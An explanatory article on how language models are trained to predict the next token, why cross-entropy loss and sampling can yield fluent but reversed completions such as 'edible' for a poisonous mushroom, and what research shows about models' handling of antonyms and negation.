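# Next-token completion in large language models, and why it can produce confidently wrong or harmful text

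## How is a language model trained to complete text?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It is a neural network, which means its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. Developers build these models in two phases. In pretraining, the longer phase, the model goes through an enormous collection of documents and predicts what comes next at each point. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly. In post-training, developers turn the resulting model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

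Completing text teaches a model grammar, many facts and much else. But the trained model can still produce a completion that is fluent, probable and wrong, and sometimes one word separates a sound answer from a dangerous one. For example, "This mushroom is ..." can end in "poisonous" or "edible". Both are ordinary English, and both appear in real documents. What training measures explains why a model might produce either word.

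### Tokens and their probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. "The" and "democracy" may each be one token, while a rarer word is split into several. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, says a vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Some are larger, such as the 262,000-token vocabulary described in Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026).

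The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into a probability distribution over the next token. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. In a simplified example where only three tokens can follow "This mushroom is", the model might give "poisonous" a probability of 0.5, "edible" 0.3 and "brown" 0.2.

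The probability of a whole text follows from these single steps. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, write it in the standard way, as a product:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × ...

The upright bar means "given". Suppose the model gives "This" a probability of 0.01 as the first token, then "mushroom" 0.001, "is" 0.2 and "poisonous" 0.5, each given the tokens before it. The sentence "This mushroom is poisonous" then has probability 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5, or one in a million. If "edible" has probability 0.3 in place of "poisonous", "This mushroom is edible" has probability 0.6 in a million. Any particular sentence is very improbable, so its probability is informative only in comparison with those of other sentences.

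### The cross-entropy loss

The training score is the cross-entropy loss. For one prediction, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. For a text of T tokens, it is the average over all of them:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

The loss on a word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the last word of "This mushroom is poisonous" had a probability of 0.5, its loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the document has "edible" there instead, the loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20, and for "brown" it is 1.61. The loss is zero when the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so lowering the loss on a text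 is the same as raising its probability. Averaged over all four words, the loss is 3.45 for the "poisonous" sentence and 3.58 for the "edible" sentence.

The formula uses only the probability the model gave to the word that occurred. The probabilities of other words matter only because they reduce the probability left for that word. The formula has no term for whether a mistaken "edible" could hurt someone.

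### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle. A program draws passages from the corpus and splits them into tokens. For each position, the model outputs a probability distribution over the next token. The correct answers are the same tokens shifted by one place, so nobody has to label the data. The program computes the loss, uses the gradient to find which direction to move each weight to reduce it, and moves every weight a small distance in that direction. In nanoGPT, a teaching program by Andrej Karpathy which Krishnamurthy quotes, the cycle is four lines of code.

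During training, the model predicts every token in a passage at once. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, attributes this to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, together with a method called teacher forcing. With teacher forcing, the model always gets the real preceding text, even where its own guess for the previous token was wrong, so it doesn't have to wait for its own output. Even small research models make many predictions during training. For Pythia, an open family of models used to study training, each step covered 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, about two million predictions, and training ran for 143,000 steps.

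The effect of one training step on the mushroom sentence is easy to compute if we consider only the three scores and ignore the weights that produce them. When "poisonous" occurs, the gradient raises its score by 0.5, the difference between 1 and its probability, and lowers the scores of "edible" and "brown" by their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2. If the scores change by these full amounts, a far larger step than developers would take, the probabilities become 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14, and the loss on "poisonous" falls from 0.69 to 0.38. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the loss as a reward scheme in which the token that occurred gets a positive reward and every other token gets zero. The other tokens lose probability only because the total must stay at 1.

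If the next document continues with "edible", the push goes the other way. Over many documents, these pushes balance when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training text. Suppose half of all passages with this opening continue with "poisonous", 30% with "edible" and 20% with "brown". A model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.03, the lowest possible. A model that gave "poisonous" 90% and the other two words 5% each would have a loss of 0.11 on half of the passages and 3.00 on the rest, for an average of 1.55.

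Real models come close to this balance for some strings but not others. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, counted what followed some 84,000 strings in the Pythia training corpus and compared the counts with the predictions of Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion weights. The match was almost perfect for a fifth of the strings, many of them boilerplate, such as code templates with only one possible continuation. It was poorest for strings that occur only once or twice in the corpus. Counting alone would give a single observed continuation a probability of 1, while the models spread their probability over many plausible continuations, which is probably the better guess for new text.

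Some of the poor matches are harder to explain. Among strings that occur at least 10,000 times, the mismatch grew with the variety of the real continuations (a rank correlation of 0.81 for the largest model). "This mushroom is" would be a short, open-ended string of this kind. The mismatch was smaller for longer inputs. Izzo built the sample to cover both rare and common strings, so the one-fifth figure does not describe ordinary text, and the models are far smaller than today's leading ones. The frequencies are best treated as the target that the loss sets, which models reach on some inputs but not others.

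### Other ways to fill a gap

Predicting the next token is one of several forms of completion, which differ in what text the model can use to make a prediction.

| Form | What the model receives | What it supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left to right | "This mushroom is" | The next token, then the one after that |
| Masked words | "This mushroom is ___, so leave it alone." | The hidden word |
| Fill in the middle | "This mushroom is" and, further on, "so we fried it in butter." | A passage of any length that joins the two |
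| Diffusion | A prompt and a block of blanks or random tokens | The whole block, over several rounds |

Left-to-right models, which the literature calls autoregressive, still dominate in 2026. Dieleman and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, which is about a rival method, both say this. Part of these models' appeal is that every step is the same task, so they can use the same weights for every step.

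Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) made the masked form prominent with *BERT*, a Google model. They wanted the model to use the words on both sides of a gap, as a person does in a cloze test (a school exercise with missing words). A deep network that could see both sides might pick up the answer indirectly, so they hid the words it had to predict. They chose 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to recover them, again with cross-entropy loss. They replaced four in five of the chosen tokens with a mask marker and one in ten with a random token, and left the remaining tenth unchanged, because the marker never appears when people later use the model. BERT was designed to interpret text rather than write long passages, and it did very well at classifying sentences and at finding the answer to a question in a given passage.

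A programmer editing the middle of a file has code above and below the cursor, but a left-to-right model can use only the code above. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian, Jun and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes a way around this without changing the model's architecture or the loss. The method splits a document at random into a beginning, a middle and an end, moves the middle after the end, and puts a marker before each piece. The model still trains from left to right, but it has already processed the end when it predicts the middle. To use the model, one supplies the beginning, the end and the marker for the middle, and the model writes until it produces a stop marker.

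Training on rearranged documents might have made models worse at ordinary prediction. To test this, the researchers trained models of eight sizes, up to 6.9 billion weights, on code and on natural language, with and without the rearrangement. Models trained with half of their documents rearranged had the same loss on normal text as models trained without rearrangement. Teaching the skill to a finished model took a lot of computation, so they recommended teaching it from the start of training.

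This form of infilling is now routine in code editors. *From Completion to Editing* (2026) lists GitHub Copilot among the tools that use it to suggest code, which the programmer accepts with the Tab key. *Mellum* (2025) describes a family of small models, each with 4 billion weights, that the software company JetBrains trained partly on infilling for hundreds of thousands of users. Left-to-right completion is also common for code when the model draws on thousands of tokens from across a project, according to *Green AI* (2026). *From Completion to Editing* reports that newer agent tools such as Claude Code, which carry out programming tasks more independently, need something more flexible than infilling.

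Diffusion language models fill in many missing tokens at once. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains the simplest kind, masked diffusion, as an extension of BERT. BERT trains on texts with a fixed 15% of the tokens hidden, while a masked diffusion model trains on texts with anything from almost none to all of them hidden. Its loss is BERT's loss divided by the share of hidden tokens and averaged over all shares. To generate text, the model starts with only blanks, proposes a token for each, keeps a few of the proposals, and repeats the process for the remaining blanks. A second kind starts with random tokens and replaces them over several rounds, so it can change any token until the end. Plain masked diffusion cannot change a token once it has kept it, although several variants now can.

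Speed is the main reason for the interest. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced Google's model of that name on 10 June 2026. The model works on blocks of 256 tokens and takes about 12 rounds per block, where a plain left-to-right model would take 256 steps. It writes around 1,500 tokens per second on a single high-end processor. Google made it by retraining a left-to-right model, Gemma 4, and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* reports that the conversion reduced quality somewhat.

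Choosing several tokens at once also has a drawback. Each choice depends on the previous draft but not on the other choices in the same round, so the results can clash. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example "she sell". In "This mushroom is ___, so ___ it", a single round could in principle fill the gaps with "poisonous" and "eat". Later rounds can repair such errors if the model allows revision. By late 2026, Inception was selling a diffusion model called Mercury 2, and NVIDIA and Google were offering others for download. Nobody had yet trained a diffusion model with as much data and computing power as the leading left-to-right models.

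### From probabilities to text

A trained left-to-right model produces a probability distribution over the next token, and a separate rule picks a token from it. The simplest rule is greedy choice, which always takes the most probable token, so "This mushroom is" ends in "poisonous" every time. The alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "edible" comes up in about three out of ten runs. With sampling, the same model can produce a warning for one user and a reassurance for another from the same prompt.

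A setting called temperature moves the program between these two behaviours. The program divides all the scores by the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "poisonous" rises to 0.66 and that of "edible" falls to 0.24, while at 2 they are 0.42 and 0.32. Close to zero, sampling becomes greedy choice. At very high values, every token becomes almost equally likely and the text becomes incoherent. Many programs also exclude all but the most probable tokens before sampling.

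The system then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The user's prompt is the first part of the text that the model continues and, as Krishnamurthy points out, has no special status in this loop.

### Base models and assistants

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues documents. Given the question "Is this mushroom edible?", it may answer, or it may just as well add four more questions, because the corpus contains quizzes and lists of frequently asked questions where one question follows another.

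Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers usually start by training it on example conversations, with the same cross-entropy loss as before. They then train it to produce answers that score highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. The first model is then trained to write answers that the second one scores highly, with a penalty for departing too far from its behavior at the start of this stage. For mathematics and programming, developers can instead use a checker, a program that runs the code or compares the final number with the known solution and rewards the model if the result is right. Some developers add a stage between pretraining and post-training. Wu and colleagues, for instance, followed 500 billion tokens of general pretraining with 100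 billion tokens that contained much more reasoning, and then trained on mathematics with a checker.

Pretraining scores the model on how much probability it gave to each token in a real document. Reinforcement learning instead rewards complete answers that the model wrote itself, which need not match any document. Pretraining also uses far more text. Krishnamurthy gives 1 to 20 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 million to 10 billion for the human-feedback stage. The finished assistant still writes one token at a time from a probability distribution. Post-training shifts that distribution, and its effects on the assistant's errors vary by method.

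### Two senses of confidence

A language model's "confidence" can mean the probability it gives to a token or an answer, or how certain its writing sounds. For example, "This mushroom is definitely edible" sounds more confident than "This mushroom might be edible." A model can be highly confident in one sense and not in the other. It may give the word "might" a probability of 0.95 because cautious field guides use it at that point, even though the word expresses doubt. It may also write "definitely" after a random draw in which that word had a probability of 0.1, and a reader who sees only the text can't tell that the word was unlikely.

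Numerical confidence does not prove correctness either. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen models on reasoning problems from four test collections. At each step, they measured how certain the model was, based on how far it had narrowed down its possible answers, and how much probability it gave to the correct one. In base models, greater certainty did not reliably come with a higher probability for the correct answer. The two were more closely linked after post-training, though less so on problems that were too hard for the model.

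Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Suppose a model gives each of 100 mushrooms a 0.8 probability of being poisonous. The model is calibrated at that level if about 80 of them are poisonous, overconfident if only 60 are, and underconfident if 95 are. Repeating the count at other probability levels shows how well calibrated the model is overall. The same test works for confidence expressed in words, as long as the words include a number. For example, one can count how many of the answers that say "I am 80% sure" are right.

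A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. If half of the mushrooms in a test are poisonous, a model that answers 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell whether a particular mushroom is poisonous. The pretraining loss compares the model's probabilities with text. A base model that gives "poisonous" a probability of 0.5 after "This mushroom is" can therefore be exactly right about how often the word comes next in documents, even if the share of mushrooms that are poisonous is quite different.

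## Why can one word reverse the meaning of a completion?

"This mushroom is poisonous" and "This mushroom is edible" differ only in the last word, but only the second describes something safe to eat. The sentences differ in polarity, which is whether a statement affirms or denies something, or gives its subject a positive or a negative predicate. Safe and unsafe, legal and illegal, and increase and decrease work the same way. Both words in each pair are the same part of speech, so either is grammatical in the same sentence, and either makes sense after the same opening. The patterns of English therefore narrow a model's candidates for the next word to a short list that includes both opposites.

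### Opposites in similar contexts

Models learn about words from the text around them, and opposites have much the same text around them. Happy and sad both go with "person", "feeling" and "day", as Diera and Scherp (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*

Opposites also often appear in the same sentence. *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) counted word pairs in 17.7 million sentences of American English. Among adjectives, 97% of opposite pairs appeared in the same sentence significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 76% of synonym pairs and 36% of unrelated pairs. Opposites were also closer together, at 14 words apart on average compared with 17 for synonyms. Writers often use them for contrast, as in "some species are edible and others are poisonous". A model trained on such sentences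 can learn that either word makes the other more likely nearby.

Language models sometimes complete a sentence with a word's opposite when it calls for a similar word. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 people with six models, two sizes each of BERT, its relative RoBERTa, and Llama 3. Given the opening "an answer is similar to a ...", people wrote "response", "reply" or "solution", but the top choice of five of the six models was "question". The models were better at naming opposites than at any other word relation tested, although the best model scored 0.57 and people scored 0.90. BERT and RoBERTa often produced an opposite even when the sentence called for something else. A good score at naming opposites may therefore reflect how often the two words appear together, and is weak evidence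 that the model will pick the right one.

### How models tell opposites apart

A model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers often compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Words with opposite meanings tend to have high cosine similarity. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains that standard methods place "hot" and "cold" close together because they appear in the same contexts, as in "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". An early remedy, counter-fitting, moves the vectors of known opposites apart after training, but someone has to supply the list of opposites.

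Two words can have very similar vectors and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for how strongly the word relates to eating and one for polarity, with "poisonous" at (10, −1) and "edible" at (10, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but the sign of the second number separates them. Real vectors are much longer, but *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, where opposites often fall into one cluster and differ along an axis within it.

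Diera and Scherp looked for the distinction between opposites and synonyms in three models: Pythia with 70 million weights, GPT-2 with 124 million and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Cosine similarity barely differed between opposites and synonyms in any of them. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal numbers, to sort word pairs into five classes, so guessing would get about one in five right. At the best layer, its accuracy on opposites was 68% for Pythia, 73% for GPT-2 and 98% for Llama. Accuracy rose with size, so the much larger models of late 2026 very probably encode the distinction too. The probe results show only that the information is present, because Diera and Scherp did not test whether the models use it to choose the next word.

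The same problem occurs with whole sentences. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) found that antonyms changed sentence vectors more than synonyms did, but less than one would expect from a reversed meaning. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.98 to its negation and 0.96 to a version with "very well" added.

Some software uses such similarity scores to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested one such check on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it missed all of them. One rewrite turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, but the check flagged only scores below 0.60. It also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, so it couldn't tell the two kinds apart. When Frias compared reversals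 and paraphrases that kept equally many of the original words, the two best embedding models ranked the paraphrase as more similar in 79% to 90% of comparisons. There were only ten pairs per condition, but the results suggest that much of the problem comes from the comparison method. A reversal usually changes one word while a paraphrase changes many, so a score that mostly tracks wording will tend to be higher for the reversal.

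### What an error costs under the loss

Cross-entropy loss gives a model no particular reason to avoid the dangerous mistake, even if the model can tell "edible" from "toxic". *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) notes that the loss ignores how near tokens are to each other. This is useful when neighbouring tokens have unrelated meanings. But it also means that when the next word in the document is "poisonous", a model gets no credit for having favoured "toxic", which would have kept the reader safe, and no extra penalty for having favoured "edible".

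Suppose that 60% of texts continue an opening with "poisonous", 20% with "toxic" and 20% with "edible", and compare two models:

| Next word | Share of texts | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| poisonous | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| toxic | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| edible | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The expected loss of model A is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.1) = 1.008. For model B, the last two terms change places, so the total is the same. But if the mushroom is poisonous, model B gives the dangerous answer, "edible", three times as often.

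Training breaks the tie by pushing both models towards the frequencies in the text, where the expected loss is 0.950. Model B would produce "edible" less often, but model A, the safer of the two, would become more dangerous because it would produce "edible" in 20% of cases instead of 10%.

Real models trained toward that target also differ from one another. Izzo compared Pythia models of the same size that were trained on the same text, but with different starting weights and document orders. Their predictions for the same string often differed moderately. The differences were smaller in larger models, so chance probably affects today's leading systems less.

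A developer could change the loss. Wu and colleagues tried versions that add a small reward for wrong tokens among the model's 100 most probable, or a small penalty for wrong tokens outside the 100. These versions still sort errors by rank, so "toxic" and "edible", which would both be near the top here, would get the same treatment. Penalising "edible" more would require labels showing which errors do harm, and the training text doesn't include them.

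### One word among five hundred

Developers usually judge pretraining by the average loss over many tokens, which can hide how well a model predicts an important word. Suppose that one token in 500 determines whether a passage affirms or denies something, and a model raises its probability for the correct token from 0.5 to 0.95. The loss on that token falls by ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.64, which lowers the average loss by 0.64/500 = 0.0013. The model could get the same improvement by raising the probability of each of the other 499 tokens by about 0.13%, for example from 0.5000 to 0.5006, without predicting the decisive word any better.

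Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that a model's average loss can be close to zero even when its output contains an error. Their example is a model that copies strings of zeros and ones. Suppose it copies one string with complete confidence, however long the string gets. Changing a single digit in a very long version barely changes the model's probabilities, so it writes out the original string and gets the changed digit wrong. The loss on that digit may be large, but it has a ceiling because the proof assumes that the software keeps every probability above some tiny minimum. The average loss therefore approaches zero as the string grows, even though the copy is still wrong. The proof also assumes that the model always chooses the most probable token and uses a common way of encoding positions. Experiments with a small transformer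 and Google's Gemma 3 4B followed the same trend, though the Gemma results were noisy.

The less accurate of two models can also have the lower average loss. Suppose one model classifies 90 of 100 mushrooms correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99, while another classifies 85 correctly and always gives 0.85. The first has an average loss of 0.47 and the second 0.42. The second model's probabilities are well calibrated, which helps a reader who can see them, but a reader who sees only the answers gets 15 wrong ones instead of 10. Veličković and colleagues saw a mismatch of this kind in a model trained to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones. On strings of the lengths used in training, which went up to 16 digits, versions of the model with lower loss tended to be more accurate. On strings of 128 digits, this relationship disappeared, and the most accurate version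 had one of the highest losses.

The calculation with 500 tokens understates the pressure on the decisive word. Training adjusts the weights for each prediction, and a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 produces a much stronger correction than one it predicted at 0.99. The decisive word also affects the text that follows. A recipe is more likely after "edible" and a list of symptoms after "poisonous", so a model that mixes up the two words also predicts the later text worse.

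In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) measured how far such effects spread. They compared sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", in four open base models with 3 to 7 billion weights. The decisive words changed the score more than other words did, but they accounted for at most half of the total change on the two grammar tests. Prins and colleagues conclude that models rely partly on cues other than the intended one. Some of the change may have a simpler cause, since a different word also changes what is likely to come next.

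### A 70/30 split

Suppose a model gives "poisonous" a probability of 0.7 and "edible" 0.3, and the mushroom is in fact poisonous. If ten people ask and the system samples from these probabilities, about three will read that the mushroom is edible. The chance that all ten get the warning is 0.7 to the tenth power, or less than 3%. If the system instead always picks the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding, all ten get the warning.

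Greedy choice is less attractive when the wrong word is more likely. If "edible" has a probability of 0.7, all ten people get "edible" under greedy choice, while about three would still get "poisonous" under sampling. Whichever word is more likely, greedy choice hides the other word's 0.3 probability. Lowering the temperature makes the less likely word rarer but doesn't eliminate it. If "poisonous" has a probability of 0.7, a temperature of 0.5 still produces "edible" in about 16% of answers.

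Long answers contain many such choices. Veličković and colleagues use the standard bound that the chance of at least one slip in N choices is at most N times the chance of a slip in each. If a field guide has 20 words that decide polarity and each has a 1% chance of coming out reversed, the bound is 20%. If the slips are independent, the chance is about 18%, so almost one such guide in five would contain a reversed statement.

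### Text before and after the gap

In "The mushroom is ___ because its toxins destroy the liver", the words after the gap show that the missing word should be something like "poisonous". A model that fills gaps can use those words, but a left-to-right model has to pick the missing word before it writes the reason. If it picks "edible", it may then write a reason why the mushroom is safe to eat.

The earlier text may reveal little about whether the next statement will be affirmative or negative. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports an experiment with 10,000 pairs of neighbouring sentences, half of them with a negation in the second sentence. A simple classifier trained to predict from the first sentence alone whether the second contained a negation was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A large language model with pages of earlier text would probably do better,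 especially if those pages named the species.

A left-to-right model can still fill the gap in the mushroom sentence correctly by scoring finished versions. Suppose it gives "poisonous" a probability of 0.7 and "edible" 0.3 at the gap, and gives the rest of the sentence a probability of one in a thousand after "poisonous" but one in a hundred thousand after "edible". Multiplying these gives 0.0007 and 0.000003, so "poisonous" gets 99.6% of the total. The model had enough information to choose well, but when it writes one token at a time, it has to choose the word before the reason can affect the choice. Putting the evidence first also works, because after "Its toxins destroy the liver, so the mushroom is", a left-to-right model has the same clue as one that fills gaps.

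Infilling helps only when the later text already exists, as in a document under revision. When someone asks a chatbot whether a mushroom is safe, there is no later text for the model to use. Even with text on both sides, a model may choose badly. In Cao and colleagues' comparison of models with human volunteers, BERT and RoBERTa, which train on two-sided context, were the models most prone to giving opposites. They beat the Llama models, which were many times larger, at naming examples of a category and parts of a whole, but Llama did better on opposites and synonyms. Because the models also differ in size and training data, it is hard to attribute any of these results to reading direction alone.

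### Matched harmful and safe statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether 16 models represent a whole statement and its opposite consistently. The models had 110 million to 9 billion weights and included versions of Llama 3 and Gemma. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one harmful and one safe. In one set of 625 pairs, the statements differed by a negation such as "not". Another set of 622 pairs also included statements with different wording, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

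Their method, Polarity-Aware CCS, builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels showing which statements are true. The researchers make two versions of each statement, one with "Yes" added and one with "No", then run both through the model and record its internal numbers at every layer. They train the probe to give each version a score between 0 and 1, so that the two scores add up to about 1 and are not both near 0.5. They treat the score as the model's internal estimate of whether the statement is true.

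They then combine the four scores for each pair. The contradiction index measures how far the model accepts both statements or rejects both:

index = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

If the "Yes" scores are 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and the "No" scores are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.20. If the "Yes" scores are instead 0.85 and 0.88, and the "No" scores are 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77, because the model seems to accept both claims. A second measure, polar consistency, compares the score for accepting the safe statement with the score for rejecting the harmful one. Values near zero indicate agreement, and negative values mean the preference flips between the "Yes" and "No" versions. Both measures test consistency rather than safety, since a model that always sided with the harmful statement could do almost as well on them.

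Larger models separated harmful statements from safe ones better. In models with at least 2 billion weights, the probe was at least 75% accurate at 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. Models with post-training were more accurate than base models and contradicted themselves less. BERT-style models gave steadier results than left-to-right models, but the two groups' typical accuracy was almost the same.

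As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while switching between the negated set and the mixed set changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. The probe was therefore responding to the negation itself, not just to an extra word. The comparison excluded models in which the probe never reached 62.5% accuracy.

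The results suggest that a consistent representation of polarity develops with size and further training, and that many layers of these fairly small models lack one. Sadiekh and colleagues note that earlier work has questioned the reliability of CCS. A probe trained without labels might detect how offensive a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true. The study also examined the models' internal representations, not the text they generated. A model could represent "edible" and "poisonous" as clear opposites and still give "edible" a probability of 0.3, because the word follows that often in its training text.

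## Do language models notice the word "not"?

Adding "not" to "This mushroom is edible" reverses its meaning but changes no other word. A model that relies mainly on which words tend to occur together may therefore predict almost the same text with "not" as without it. Since 2019, researchers have tested for this by giving models both versions of a sentence and comparing the predictions.

### The robin test

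Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested two sizes of BERT on sentences from a 1983 psychology experiment, each beginning with a familiar subject such as a robin, a daisy or a hammer. Ettinger compared the probabilities the models gave to two endings, one true and one false. The true ending is "bird" for "A robin is a ..." and "tree" for "A robin is not a ...". Both models gave the true ending the higher probability in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negated ones. The larger model's top five words after "A robin is not a" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

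We would expect these scores from a model that ignored "not" completely, but BERT did much better on some other sentences. Ettinger also tested 16 items from a later experiment, including some that people might really say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ...", which could end in "easy" or "difficult". On the natural negated sentences, the larger BERT gave the true ending the higher probability every time, and the smaller one did so 87.5% of the time. On the natural affirmative sentences, they scored 75% and 62.5%. A model that ignored "not" couldn't do well on both, because "not" changes which ending is true. On less natural negated sentences, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ...", both models scored 0% again.

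Ettinger suspects that the natural sentences were easier because similar statements are more common in the training text. People write that quitting isn't easy far more often than they write that a robin is not a tree. The test had too few items for the exact percentages to mean much, but the contrast is consistent with a model that has learned particular negated phrases rather than a general rule for "not".

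People briefly respond in a similar way. The 1983 experiment measured a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and reflects how expected the word was. This response indicated that "bird" was also the more expected word after "A robin is not a". A model's word probabilities may be closer to this quick expectation than to a judgement about truth.

### Facts, distractions and invented subjects

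Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They took factual sentences with a missing word from a collection called LAMA and inserted "not" or a similar word to make 42,867 negated sentences. They tested the two BERT models and three others of the time. The larger BERT's top prediction for "Birds can ..." was "fly", with a probability of about 0.61. Its top prediction for "Birds cannot ..." was also "fly", with a higher probability of 0.74.

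In most comparisons, the models ranked possible words in nearly the same order with and without the negation, with a rank correlation above 0.85. Replacing the subject, for example Einstein with Newton, usually changed the order more than adding "not" did. Despite these high correlations, the top word often changed. For the larger BERT, it stayed the same in 31% of common-sense sentences and 54% of one large group of facts from Wikidata. Some changes were sensible. For example, a model completed "Lexus is owned by" with "Toyota" and "Lexus is not owned by" with "Ferrari".

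The researchers also tested whether an irrelevant word could mislead BERT. They took sentences that the larger model had completed correctly and put a wrong answer and a question mark in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ...". In this example, BERT chose "talk" with a probability of about 0.82. More plausible words lowered accuracy more. On the largest group of facts, about 7,000 sentences, accuracy fell from 100% to 78% when the word was random, to 52% when it was a correct answer to a similar question, and to 40% when it was one of the model's own highly ranked wrong answers. Even with 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." between the misleading word and the sentence to complete, accuracy recovered only to 59%.

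A denial has to name what it denies. "This mushroom is not edible" contains the word "edible", and if a word's presence in the text makes a model more likely to produce it again, the warning can push the model towards the wrong answer.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text for a model to learn from them. To test this, they trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The corpus described 200 invented subjects in ten groups, using 20 adjectives that formed ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". Subjects in a group shared their properties, and any subject that was good was also not bad. The training data included both kinds of sentence for 70% of the subjects but only one kind for the rest, so the model had to infer the other.

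| Training | Seen sentences | Unseen sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filling in missing words | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Further training to label sentences true or false | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The scores were the same for positive and negative sentences. BERT had memorised its training sentences but mostly failed to infer that something good is not bad. Half of the corpus was negative, so the rarity of negation can't explain this failure. Kassner and Schütze point to the training objective, which encourages a model to fill a gap with the word used in similar sentences. The sentence most similar to a negated one is often its positive version, whose answer is wrong for the negated sentence.

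The perfect score after labelling shows that BERT's design did not prevent it from learning what "not" does. The false sentences were true ones with "not" added or removed, so the model had to use the word to tell them apart. Still, some of the jump from 0.2 to 1.0 may come from the change in task, because choosing between true and false is easier than choosing among 20 adjectives. The invented language was also far simpler than English.

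### Are the prompts fair?

Two common complaints about these tests are that hardly anyone would say "A robin is not a tree" unprompted, and that "A robin is not a ..." has countless true endings. Pretraining is a further complication because it scores a model on how well it predicts the next text in a document. After "Birds cannot", the next word may well be "fly", perhaps in a passage about ostriches or in a quiz. A model could have good reason to predict "fly" and still fail the test.

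Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, argue that the early tests did not separate a lack of context from a failure to understand negation. Portele, Boila and colleagues note in *Pragmatic reasoning in context* that people, too, seem to process negation more easily when it fits the context. Gubelmann and Handschuh therefore supplied a context, as in "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ...". Almost any activity would fit except "sail", which can be ruled out without any knowledge of the world. To make the test hard, they often made the disliked activity the one the model had rated most likely for that person.

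Gubelmann and Handschuh concluded that nearly all the language models they tested were sensitive to negation. Their best model, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on Wikipedia sentences, repeated the activity from the prompt in about 8% of cases when the person described disliked it, and in 52% when the person tried to do it as often as possible.

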